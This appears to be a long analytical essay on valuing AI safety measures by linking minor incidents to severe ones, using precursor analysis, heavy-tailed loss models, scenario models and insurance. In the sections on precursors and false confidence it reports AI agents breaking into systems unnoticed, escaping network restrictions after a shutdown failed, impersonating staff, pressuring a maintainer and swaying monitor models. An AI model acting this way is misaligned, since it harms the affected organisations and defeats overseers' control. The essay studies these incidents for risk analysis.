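In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers often draw these numbers as a triangle, with the major injury at the top. In 1966 Frank Bird produced a new version from 1.7 million accident reports from almost 300 companies. For every serious injury, it had 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged property and 600 near misses.

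People use the triangle to support two separate claims. One is that the ratio of minor to severe accidents is stable. The other is that reducing minor accidents will reduce severe ones.

The evidence for a stable ratio of minor to severe incidents is poor. British data from the mid-1990s show 207 major injuries, 1,402 injuries that kept people off work for at least three days, and 2,754 minor injuries for each death. A 1991 study of work in confined spaces found only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death. Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because his files are lost.

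Even a stable ratio of minor to severe accidents wouldn't show that preventing the minor ones prevents the severe ones. Suppose a factory has 290 cut hands and 10 dropped crane loads for every death, and the dropped loads cause all the deaths. Gloves that prevented every cut would eliminate 97% of the minor incidents but none of the deaths, while better crane chains could eliminate all the deaths and barely change the number of minor incidents.

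So the triangle is useful for valuation only if the minor incidents that a measure prevents share causes with severe ones. Heinrich thought they generally did. Later findings conflict. Saloniemi and Oksanen found that minor and severe accidents had different causes, while Wright and van der Schaaf, who studied British railways, found that the causes were consistent.

### Evidence from 27,446 mines

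The largest test is *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018), which covers 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. US mines must report injuries and also certain dangerous events, such as roof falls and gas explosions, even if nobody gets hurt. Yorio and Moore counted each mine's incidents in one year and checked whether anyone died there in the next year. The table gives the factor by which each extra incident multiplied the odds of a death.

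| Incident | Number | Effect on odds of a death next year | Effect after adjusting for hours worked and other incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | × 6.63 | × 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | × 1.10 | × 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | × 1.19 | × 1.01 (not significant) |
| Dangerous event without injury | 22,140 | × 1.08 | × 1.02 |

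The adjustment matters because a large mine has more incidents of every kind, including deaths. A safety programme doesn't make the mine smaller, so an analyst should use the last column.

After the adjustment, ordinary injuries no longer predicted deaths, but dangerous events in which nobody was hurt still did. About three quarters of those events were falls of rock from a mine's roof or working face, which could easily have killed someone. In the year before a death, mines had almost seven times as many of these events per hour worked as other mines, but only about twice as many injuries that led to missed workdays.

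This fits the idea that shared causes matter more than the number of incidents, but mine type could also explain the result. Yorio and Moore adjusted for mine size but not mine type. Nearly half the mines produced sand and gravel, and gravel pits have no roof to fall in. If underground mines are deadlier for other reasons too, roof falls would predict deaths even if preventing them saved no lives.

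The shape of the triangle also depended on how Yorio and Moore sorted the injuries. When they grouped mines by total working days lost or restricted, mines with 1–16 days were no more likely to have a death the next year than those with none, after adjusting for hours worked. Mines with more than 100 days had 2.7 times the odds of those with none. That looks more like Heinrich's triangle, but they tried several groupings before settling on this one. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), which uses data from the same regulator, also concludes that less severe incidents can predict deaths the following year, with "significant nuances and caveats".

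Yorio and Moore expect that reducing minor incidents would reduce deaths by some unknown proportion. Their data can't establish that it would reduce deaths at all, because bad management may cause both minor incidents and deaths in a mine, and giving miners gloves would prevent some minor injuries without improving the management.

An analyst could still use the results to estimate the most a measure might be worth. Suppose a mine has a 1% yearly chance of one death. If the adjusted figure for dangerous events is entirely causal, preventing one such event lowers that chance by about 0.02 percentage points, which is worth roughly $2,800 if a statistical life is valued at $14.2 million. The unadjusted figure would give about $10,500. For preventing an ordinary injury, the added value from a lower risk of death is indistinguishable from zero.

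### The Texas City refinery explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit when they overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid. At one point the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. Relief valves opened and sent the liquid into a drum with a stack open to the air. The liquid shot out of the stack and exploded. According to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the accident killed 15 people, injured 180 and caused more than $1.5 billion in financial losses.

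Carolyn Merritt, chair of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, said that in assessing risk at its refineries, BP had focused on personal safety rather than process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases (Claims Journal, 2007). Asked about the industry's claims of improved safety, she replied that BP measured its record by injuries to individuals, such as those from slips, falls and vehicle accidents (Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*).

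A plant's record on minor injuries can improve while its risk of an explosion gets worse. Handrails and non-slip floors prevent falls but have no effect on a faulty level gauge in a distillation tower. An analyst who used Heinrich's ratio to credit the handrails with preventing explosions would have greatly overestimated their value.

Other warnings would have been more useful. The unit had a long history of releases, fires and other incidents, and the final report has appendices on earlier incidents with the same drum system and earlier problems in the same tower during startups. Those incidents and problems had the same mechanism as the disaster, whether or not anyone was hurt.

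The industry later changed what it measures. The CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* describes a 2010 standard that sorts process safety indicators into four tiers, two for public reporting and two for use within a plant. BP began to track fires, flammable gas releases, spills and overdue equipment tests. Most of these have a low direct cost, but managers can learn far more about explosions from them than from a count of minor injuries.

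### Precursor analysis

A better method than applying a ratio is precursor analysis, which nuclear regulators have long used. For each near miss, the analyst notes which barriers had already failed and estimates the chance that the remaining ones would have failed too. A barrier is anything that stands between the event and severe harm, such as an alarm, an access restriction or a person who must approve an action. Then:

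expected severe cost = Σ over near misses (chance of becoming severe × loss if severe)

Suppose a company's AI agents step outside their permissions 200 times a year without doing any damage. Each time, three barriers remain: an access control that fails 1 time in 50, a monitor that misses 1 case in 20, and a shutdown system that fails 1 time in 50. If these failures are independent, all three fail in 1 case in 50,000. If that would cause a $500 million loss, the expected cost is:

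200 × 1/50,000 × $500 million = $2 million a year

Each near miss therefore has an expected cost of $10,000, even though it did no harm. A measure that prevents half of them is worth $1 million a year before subtracting what the measure costs.

The company can't check the figure of 1 in 50,000 against its own history, because it would expect such a loss only once in 250 years. But it can test each barrier separately. Five hundred shutdown drills, for example, would produce about ten failures if the estimate of 1 in 50 is right.

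The assumption that barriers fail independently needs the most scrutiny. If the shutdown system relies on the same software as the monitor, it may also fail in half the cases where the monitor fails. The chance of a severe outcome then rises to 1 in 2,000, and the expected cost rises to $50 million a year.

AI already shows signs of this problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used AI models to help investigate OpenAI agents that had hacked into other companies' systems. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that these models, which were similar to the ones under investigation, were often swayed by the agents' reasoning. A monitor built on a model similar to the one it watches could be fooled in the same way.

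A real near miss can also show which barriers work. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model got around network restrictions during training. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and someone acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it manually. One failure isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, but a company that had assumed the shutdown would fail 1 time in 50 should raise its estimate.

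Analysts should rate near misses individually where they can, because an average may hide a few that account for nearly all the risk. The same $2 million could come from 199 near misses that each had a 1-in-10-million chance of disaster and one with a chance of about 1 in 250. Preventing the 199 would be worth about $10,000 in total.

The number of near misses also doesn't reflect improvements to the barriers. If the company in the example halves the failure rate of its shutdown system, its estimated severe losses fall from $2 million to $1 million a year, but it still records 200 near misses. The $2 million is an estimate for the severe band, so an analyst who has another estimate of the same losses, for example from a scenario model, should compare the two and not add them.

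### Which AI incidents are precursors?

For an AI incident, the question to ask is what else would have had to go wrong for the outcome to be severe.

| Minor incident | What would make it severe | Extra credit for preventing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A chatbot gives the wrong address for a restaurant | Nothing plausible | None |
| An agent sends the police a false tip | Officers act on it without checking | Some, for a possible wrongful arrest |
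| A user gets past a filter on insults | A separate filter on weapons has the same weakness | Only if the weakness really is shared |
| An agent uses a system it had no permission to use | The system is critical, and monitoring and shutdown fail | Potentially large |

The police tip is a real case. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder through a form on a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police.

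Whether two incidents share a mechanism depends partly on how broadly the analyst describes it. A wrong restaurant address and a wrong drug dose are both factual errors, but a measure that prevents one may not prevent the other. Connecting the chatbot to an up-to-date map fixes addresses but not doses, while training it to admit uncertainty might help with both. An analyst should therefore give a measure extra credit only if it would also work against the severe version of the error.

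By this test, the analyst does not add value for preventing severe incidents just because the misuse filter from the earlier examples averts 125 small ones. The filter may also stop someone from planning a large attack, but the analyst has to estimate that effect directly.

A test from October 2026 is a stronger candidate for precursor value. Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, was testing agents built on Google's Gemini. The agents had the impossible task of finding the answers to maths problems that didn't exist, and instructions never to give up. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events in which agents probed the research group's site and impersonated staff, but didn't access any private data. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* adds that some agents kept looking for ways to reach the real site after Trajectory Labs had moved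 the test to a copy.

The direct harm was probably no more than some lost staff time. But the agents had crossed a boundary, deceived people and worked around new restrictions, all of which could also happen in a severe incident. A more valuable target with weaker defences might have suffered serious damage.

That chance would be hard to estimate. The agents made more than 36,000 requests in three hours, but these were all part of one episode and don't count as 36,000 near misses. The agents were also told never to give up, so the test is a poor guide to how often ordinary agents do this. If experts' estimates of the chance of severe harm are too far apart to use, the analyst should list the event as a precursor without assigning it a value.

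The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported a similar episode in August. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 test runs, and investigators found no resulting harm. In one run, an agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused. The refusal blocked the attempt, so an analyst would want to know how often other maintainers would refuse. But 10 in 122 isn't a harm rate for commercial products, because AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and turned off some safety filters, as its *Incident Report* explains.

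Incidents that look alike can also have different causes. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* compares three cases from the summer of 2026 in which agents exceeded their authority during security tests. It argues that the control failures differed materially and that treating them as one problem will lead to the wrong fix. In precursor analysis, a measure against one cause therefore shouldn't get credit for preventing all three.

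The most serious of those cases does fit Heinrich's pattern. OpenAI's agents broke into several systems over two months, without anyone noticing, before they reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Stopping the earlier intrusions might well have prevented the later one. But people examined this history because it ended badly. Estimating how often small intrusions lead to large ones also requires counting the small ones that didn't. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of which have caused no real-world harm, so those investigations could eventually provide that count.

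### The value of learning from minor incidents

Reporting a minor incident can be worth more than preventing it, if the report leads someone to fix a serious weakness. A rough formula is:

learning value = chance of a fix × yearly harm the fix prevents × years it lasts − cost of reporting and investigating

Suppose the company with 200 near misses spends $3,000 investigating each one, or $600,000 in total. The investigations have a 50% chance of revealing a way to halve the access control's failure rate, which would save $1 million a year for three years. The learning value is $1.5 million minus $600,000, or $900,000. If managers file the reports and change nothing, the learning value is minus $600,000.

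*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that existing reporting relies mostly on public data, which leaves out an agent's browser history and chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes before acting). A news story may report that an agent bought the wrong thing, but not whether it misunderstood its instructions or obeyed a malicious web page. Investigators need to know which, because the two causes need different fixes. Eurasia Review's article proposes a standard near-miss report that would cover the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how people contained the incident, and what effects followed.

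Other companies can benefit from these reports too, so they are usually worth more to society than to the company that writes them. Companies therefore have too little reason to share what they learn. US agencies published voluntary practices for such incidents in October 2026, but companies still mostly don't have to report them. Reports are also less useful when they are late. OpenAI took 84 days to tell an Australian government agency that its agents had breached one of the agency's websites, which left the agency less able to protect itself in the meantime.

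A measure that prevents minor incidents can reduce how much a company learns if it hides their cause. If a filter silently blocks an agent's unauthorised requests, the company records fewer incidents but may never find out why the agent keeps making those requests. Logging the blocked requests and investigating a sample would preserve most of the information.

### False confidence

A good record on minor incidents can also lead people to neglect severe risks. The US workplace safety regulator focused its inspections on sites with high injury rates. EHS Today's *CSB* (2007) reports that investigators criticised this focus after the Texas City refinery explosion. The regulator had done only one planned process safety inspection at the refinery, in 1998, despite fatal accidents there over two decades.

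Anderson and Denkl made a similar criticism of the oil and gas industry in 2010. Minor accidents had fallen significantly, but deaths had stopped falling five to eight years earlier. They blamed an approach that drew supervisors' attention to common, less serious risks.

A low count of AI incidents may just mean that nobody is looking for them. OpenAI's agents broke into systems unnoticed for two months, and a count of detected incidents during that time would have included none of their intrusions.

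False confidence can turn a successful programme into a harmful one. Suppose the company in the example halves its near misses from 200 to 100 a year. Encouraged by the trend, managers cut spending on monitoring and shutdown drills, and the chance that a near miss becomes severe rises from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 20,000:

100 × 1/20,000 × $500 million = $2.5 million

The expected cost of severe incidents has risen by $500,000 a year while the number of near misses has halved. BP made cuts of this kind at Texas City, and the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that they affected training, fire drills and safety meetings. To catch the problem, a company needs to keep testing its barriers even when it has few incidents to report.

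## Estimating severe harms that have not yet happened

Precursor analysis needs near misses to study and barriers to test. For some severe harms, such as an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a country's hospitals, an analyst may have neither. Averaging past losses instead can give a badly wrong estimate when losses are heavy-tailed.

### Why past averages mislead

The usual way to describe heavy-tailed losses is the Pareto distribution:

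chance that a loss exceeds *x* = (*m*/*x*)^*a*

Here *m* is the smallest possible loss and *a* is the tail index, with lower values giving a heavier tail. If *m* is $1,000 and *a* is 1.2, about 6% of losses exceed $10,000 and 1 in 4,000 exceeds $1 million. The average loss is *am*/(*a* − 1), or $6,000, although 88% of losses are smaller than that.

The largest fraction *q* of events causes this share of the total loss:

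share = *q*^((*a* − 1)/*a*)

The formula comes from multiplying *q* by the average of the largest fraction *q* of losses, then dividing by the average of all losses. That fraction consists of the losses above *m* × *q*^(−1/*a*), and the losses above any threshold average *a*/(*a* − 1) times that threshold.

| Tail index | Share of total loss from the top 1% of events |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
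| 1.5 | 22% |
| 1.2 | 46% |
| 1.1 | 66% |

Suppose a company has recorded 100 incidents from a distribution with a tail index of 1.2. There is a 37% chance that none of them belongs to the costliest 1% of incidents, which cause 46% of losses in the long run. In that case, the recorded average would be around $3,250, compared with a true average of $6,000. More than 80% of records this short understate the true average, although a record that includes an enormous loss will overstate it.

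If the tail index is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, accept that the world's money is finite, but point out that infinite-mean distributions often fit real losses best. The average of observed losses may never stabilize, because sooner or later a new loss outweighs all the earlier ones. An analyst can make the average finite by capping losses, but then the answer depends on the cap. With a tail index of 0.74, raising the cap from $100 billion to $1 trillion nearly doubles the expected loss.

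### How heavy the tail is for cyber and AI losses

Most of the evidence on cyber losses points to a very heavy tail. Chen and Wang cite studies that put the tail index at 0.6–0.7, which is about the same as for nuclear accidents and low enough to make the average loss infinite. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examined losses from 2008 to 2020 and also found infinite averages in most business sectors. But *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) found a tail index well above 1, which would make the average finite, so an analyst can't safely assume that the average is either finite or infinite.

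Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 to study cyber events that hit more than one organisation. They found over 150, including four that cost about $1 billion or more. Because claims don't show the full economic loss, the researchers measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from that year. All four billion-dollar events ranked in the top ten by this measure.

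The best fit has a tail index of 0.74, so an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. Each tenfold step up in size therefore adds about 1.8 times as much expected loss as the step below it. Extrapolating from the largest event in the data gives an estimate of one loss of at least $200 billion about every 206 years.

That figure is very uncertain. When Henderson and colleagues refitted the distribution to 10,000 random resamples of their data, the standard deviation of the 206-year estimate was 621 years. Two other distributions, which both make enormous events rarer, fitted slightly better, but the difference was too small to be meaningful. The number of victims is also only a rough guide to the cost.

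More data on past incidents might not help. Most cyberattackers want money, and crashing systems that everyone relies on is rarely the best way to get it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that past incidents therefore under-represent attacks by people who want to cause as much damage as possible. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that such a person causes a disaster worse than anything an ordinary criminal would do. The worst 1% of years would then be the ones with those disasters, and no amount of data on ordinary crime would show how bad they are.

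Insurers don't yet have claims histories for AI agents, according to *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates from public data that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, while the largest losses grew. In 2022 a typical case was an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google over AI-generated falsehoods that the company said had cost it tens of millions of dollars. The data are noisy, and the lead author works for a company that insures AI. But if the pattern is real, the average loss per incident could rise while the incident rate falls.

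### How scenario models work

When past losses are a poor guide, analysts can build an estimate from the steps that would lead to the harm.

1. Describe each pathway: who attacks, what they attack and how. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps pathways for six kinds of catastrophe, without numbers.
2. Estimate the number of attempts per year.
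3. Estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds. If the attacker must complete several steps, multiply the chance of completing each one, given success in the steps before it.
4. Estimate the harm from one success.
5. Make the same estimates for a world in which attackers have the AI system.
6. Subtract the harm without AI from the harm with it, and add up the pathways.

As a formula:

added harm = Σ over pathways [(attempts × chance × harm per success, with AI) − (attempts × chance × harm per success, without AI)]

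Some steps can be completed in more than one way. If an attacker can get into a network by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, and each method independently works 10% of the time, the chance of getting in is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. Counting only one method would understate the risk by almost half.

### Added harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) apply this method to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. They start from GovAI's estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year and divide that cost among ten pathways. They then assume that the model leads to extra attacks and estimate how often those attacks succeed. The table shows four of the pathways.

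| Pathway | Attempts a year without AI | Harm per success | Extra attempts with AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Added harm a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing and account takeover | 80 million | $10,000 | 20% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Business email scams | 2 million | $250,000 | 15% | 20% | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 50,000 | $4 million | 10% | 60% | $12 billion |
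| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | $3 billion | 2% | 0.2% | $7 million |

For phishing, the calculation is 80 million × 20% × 12% × $10,000 = $19.2 billion. The 60% for ransomware comes from a test in which the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts.

All ten pathways add up to $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through the developer's servers. Anterola and colleagues adjust this total for other ways of releasing the model, and repeat the calculation for the low and high ends of GovAI's range for the cost of cybercrime:

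| Who can use the model | Cybercrime costs $100 billion | Cybercrime costs $500 billion | Cybercrime costs $1 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone, by downloading it | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's servers | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
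| Vetted customers | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The tenfold spread across each row comes from the baseline alone. It includes no uncertainty about the number of extra attacks, their success rate or the effect of restricting access.

Anterola and colleagues call their parameters illustrative and say nobody should base release decisions on them without independent validation. They chose the figures for each pathway to add up to $500 billion, and their adjustments for restricted access have no source. Their firmest conclusion is that unrestricted public access would add more than $1 billion a year in harm. This conclusion holds across their whole range for the baseline.

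Their baseline also looks wrong for the largest attacks. It implies about seven successful attacks a year that cost at least $3 billion each, but the historical dataset that Henderson and colleagues used has only 24 cyber events above $800 million in 30 years. Some large attacks surely go unrecorded, but probably not most of them.

Other choices could raise or lower the total. The calculation applies the AI success rates only to extra attacks. If existing attackers in the six less sophisticated pathways achieved the same rates, the total would rise to about $164 billion. The estimate also does not account for defenders' use of AI. Anterola and colleagues calculate that if better defences cancelled half the added harm from the least sophisticated attacks, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. They also estimate the success rate for ransomware against large companies by multiplying the probabilities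 of the individual steps, which gives 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% they use.

Very little of the total comes from catastrophes. About 73% comes from phishing, email scams and other attacks that need little skill. The two pathways with losses in the billions per attack add only about $10 million a year, because the calculation assumes that at most 0.2% of the extra attempts succeed. If 10% succeeded, as with existing attempts in the same baseline, those two pathways would add $600 million a year. An analyst estimating harm in the most severe band therefore needs good evidence on that success rate.

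### Why there is no number for biological attacks

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a numerical estimate. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody has useful data on attempts, success rates or casualties. Analysts would therefore have almost no way to check an estimate for bioterrorism, whereas they can correct a bad estimate for phishing as new data come in.

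Tests of AI models mostly cover the early, informational stages of an attack, so they don't fill the gap. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of forming a workable plan and then a 1-in-1,000 chance of completing the physical work, for an overall chance of 1 in 2,000. A perfect AI planner could at most double that, to 1 in 1,000, while an AI system that made the physical work ten times as likely to succeed would raise it to 1 in 200. No single test covers every stage of an attack, is hard enough for current models, and has been validated by outside groups.

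Anterola and colleagues also warn against taking much comfort from the physical barriers. Automated laboratories and biological design tools are weakening them, and an attacker who fails by one route may succeed by another. For now, an analyst should list the risk without assigning it a monetary value.

### Asking experts

Structured expert elicitation can provide estimates when data are missing. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and then revise their own. This reduces the influence of whoever is most senior or speaks first. Organisers can also ask practice questions with known answers to see which experts are overconfident.

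Asking experts about specific steps usually helps, because estimating the overall chance of an AI catastrophe mixes many judgements together. A security specialist, for example, may know how often a particular attacker would get past a particular control. The analyst asks for a range for each step, then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value from each range and multiplies the values together. Repeating this thousands of times produces a distribution for the whole pathway. The simulation shows how uncertainty in the inputs affects the result, but it can't correct inputs that are wrong.

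Anterola and colleagues describe a method for estimating harms from AI misuse that have not yet happened. It combines Delphi panels, language models that simulate experts, and Monte Carlo simulation. The cyber study they draw on used human experts for only one of its nine scenarios, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. Anterola and colleagues have not yet run the simulation themselves, and they hope that future panels will replace their figures. For biology, they recommend panels that include weapons specialists and people who work on biodefence as well as biosecurity researchers.

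How an analyst combines expert estimates can matter as much as the estimates. Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of a $10 billion catastrophe at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 270, which gives an expected cost of $37 million a year, but it depends almost entirely on the highest estimate. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is about 1 in 2,150, which gives an expected cost of $4.6 million a year, but it gives a very low estimate as much weight as a very high one. Neither is always right, so the analyst should report both, along with the individual estimates.

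### What insurers can price

Insurers have long priced rare events by splitting expected losses into frequency (how often claims occur) and severity (how much each claim costs). Pricing works best when they can estimate both and when claims are independent, so that premiums from many customers cover the claims of a few.

| AI harm | Frequency | Severity | Can insurers price it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
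| Routine chatbot or agent errors | High and measurable | Usually small | Yes |
| A major failure at one company | Low | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars | Partly, with a limit on payouts |
| Failure of an AI model that thousands of companies use | Low, with little history | Billions of dollars, all at once | Only to a limited extent |
| AI-assisted bioterrorism or loss of control of an AI system | Unknown | Possibly above $50 billion | Hardly at all |

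AI changes too fast for past insurance claims to be a reliable guide even to routine errors. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that insurers use performance tests instead, and adjust premiums for how much a customer uses AI. An analyst could use the same tests to estimate harm rates.

Cover for larger losses is scarce. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re, which insures other insurers, covers AI model errors for up to $50 million, and that the largest AI companies can't buy the billions of dollars of cover they want. According to *The coverage gap*, a newsletter article, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. Insurers are much more worried about a faulty AI model that causes thousands of claims at once. This concern is realistic because three companies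 supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) checks such a failure against the usual conditions for insurance. The failure is easier to insure because its timing is random and customers can't cause it. But the losses aren't independent, and few customers could afford a premium that covered the worst case. For example, a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $10 billion loss has an expected cost of $10 million a year. If an insurer had to keep the full $10 billion available, at a cost of 5% a year, the premium would have to exceed $500 million a year.

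For the same reason, an analyst shouldn't use the premium for a rare disaster as an estimate of expected harm. In this example, it would be more than 50 times too high. An insurer's refusal to cover a disaster isn't evidence that the disaster is likely either, because the insurer may lack the capital. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

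*Underwriting the Agent Economy* expects private insurers to offer some cover for AI catastrophes below $50 billion and virtually none above that. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes requiring the major AI developers to insure specifically against catastrophic risks, ideally through a specialised insurer they jointly own. Such an insurer would have a strong reason to produce better estimates of these risks, because its owners would pay for its mistakes.

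### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Each year, the US Treasury describes a hypothetical terrorist attack and requires insurers to estimate what it would cost them. This exercise is part of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created after the attacks of September 11 to share the cost of extreme terrorist attacks with private insurers. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for AI.

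In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The Treasury specifies where the plane crashes, what kinds of buildings are affected and how quickly the cloud service recovers. Insurers use their coverage records to estimate property damage, business losses and disability claims, and work out how much they and the government would pay. A contractor combines their answers and removes the companies' names.

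All but small insurers have been required to participate since 2017, and at least 90% of the relevant companies respond. The programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants caused losses of more than $240 billion.

The exercise would be useful for AI, but insurers would estimate only the severity of an attack, because the scenario assumes the attack happens. A valuation also needs its frequency. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the discipline of underwriting would reduce exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible disasters. That seems doubtful for this exercise, because insurers can accurately estimate the damage from an event that will almost certainly never happen.

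Insured losses are also only part of the harm. If a disaster destroys $30 billion of property and half of it is uninsured, insurers will report $15 billion. The analyst has to add the rest, along with deaths and other harms that the policies don't fully cover.

Another objection is that AI disasters could be global and set off other disasters, while the terrorism scenarios are narrow and local. Carpenter and colleagues reply that insurers would still know how to value some of the damage, whether or not AI caused it, and that trying would cost little. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a US think tank, argues that the terrorism programme is a poor fit for cyber risk, partly because most cyber incidents aren't terrorism. This is a stronger argument against using the programme to pay for AI losses than against copying its annual exercise.

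### From severe harm to averted harm

None of these methods directly gives the value of a safety measure. They estimate the harm that might happen, and a measure should get credit only for the change it makes to the probability or the size of that harm:

averted severe harm = (chance × loss without the measure) − (chance × loss with the measure)

Suppose again that a $10 billion attack has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000. A filter that lowers the chance by 20% averts $2 million of the $10 million expected loss. A response team that leaves the chance unchanged but limits the damage to $8 billion also averts $2 million. Together they avert $3.6 million and not $4 million, because the team has fewer attacks to respond to:

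$10 million − (0.8/1,000 × $8 billion) = $3.6 million

Anterola and colleagues estimate in their central case that adding safety filters to a public model reduces the added harm from $67.9 billion to $39.3 billion a year, averting $28.6 billion. Only about $5 million of that comes from the two pathways in which a single attack causes billions of dollars in losses, and the rest comes from lower severity bands.

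Displacement could reduce even the $28.6 billion. If half the blocked activity moves to an equally useful model without filters, the figure falls to $14.3 billion. As more such models become available, the same filters will avert less harm.

Often the analyst will need to combine several sources. Suppose insurers estimate that a particular AI disaster would cost $50 billion, experts put its yearly chance at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and tests suggest that a safety measure would stop a fifth of the attempts:

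Low estimate: 1/100,000 × $50 billion × 20% = $100,000 a year

High estimate: 1/1,000 × $50 billion × 20% = $10 million a year

The hundredfold range comes entirely from the experts' disagreement about frequency. A more precise estimate of the damage would barely narrow the range, so the analyst should spend any remaining time on estimating the frequency.

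## Weighing many small harms against a rare catastrophe

The standard way to combine minor harms with a rare catastrophe is to add up their expected values. A dollar of expected harm then counts the same whether it comes from thousands of small frauds or from a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster. The usual justification is that someone who always picks the option with the least expected harm will probably suffer less harm over many such choices. That argument is weaker for a disaster so large that there would be no later choices to make.

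A more immediate problem is that analysts have to guess the probability of a catastrophe, and that guess can outweigh everything they have measured. The misuse filter costs $3 million and, by the more generous estimate, averts $425,000 in fraud a year. The table combines these figures with different guesses about how much the filter lowers the yearly chance of a $10 billion catastrophe.

| Guessed reduction in yearly chance | Expected catastrophic harm averted | Net value of the filter |
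| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | −$2.6 million |
| 1 in 1 million | $10,000 | −$2.6 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | −$1.6 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | +$7.4 million |
| 1 in 100 | $100 million | +$97.4 million |

Miscounting the frauds by half would change the net value by about $200,000. Moving the catastrophe's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 changes it by $9 million, and no available data could show which guess is closer. Leaving the catastrophe out is also a guess, equivalent to choosing the first row.

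### Jones's calculation of what to spend on existential risk

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns existential risk, which here means the risk that AI kills everyone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from a value of a statistical life (VSL) of about $10 million:

1% risk of death × $10 million = $100,000 per person

That is more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger is up to 20 years away, people could spread the payment over that time, at roughly 5% of GDP a year.

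This would be the right amount only if the money removed the whole risk, so Jones also models how well spending works:

remaining risk = unavoidable part + avoidable part × e^(−*k* × spending)

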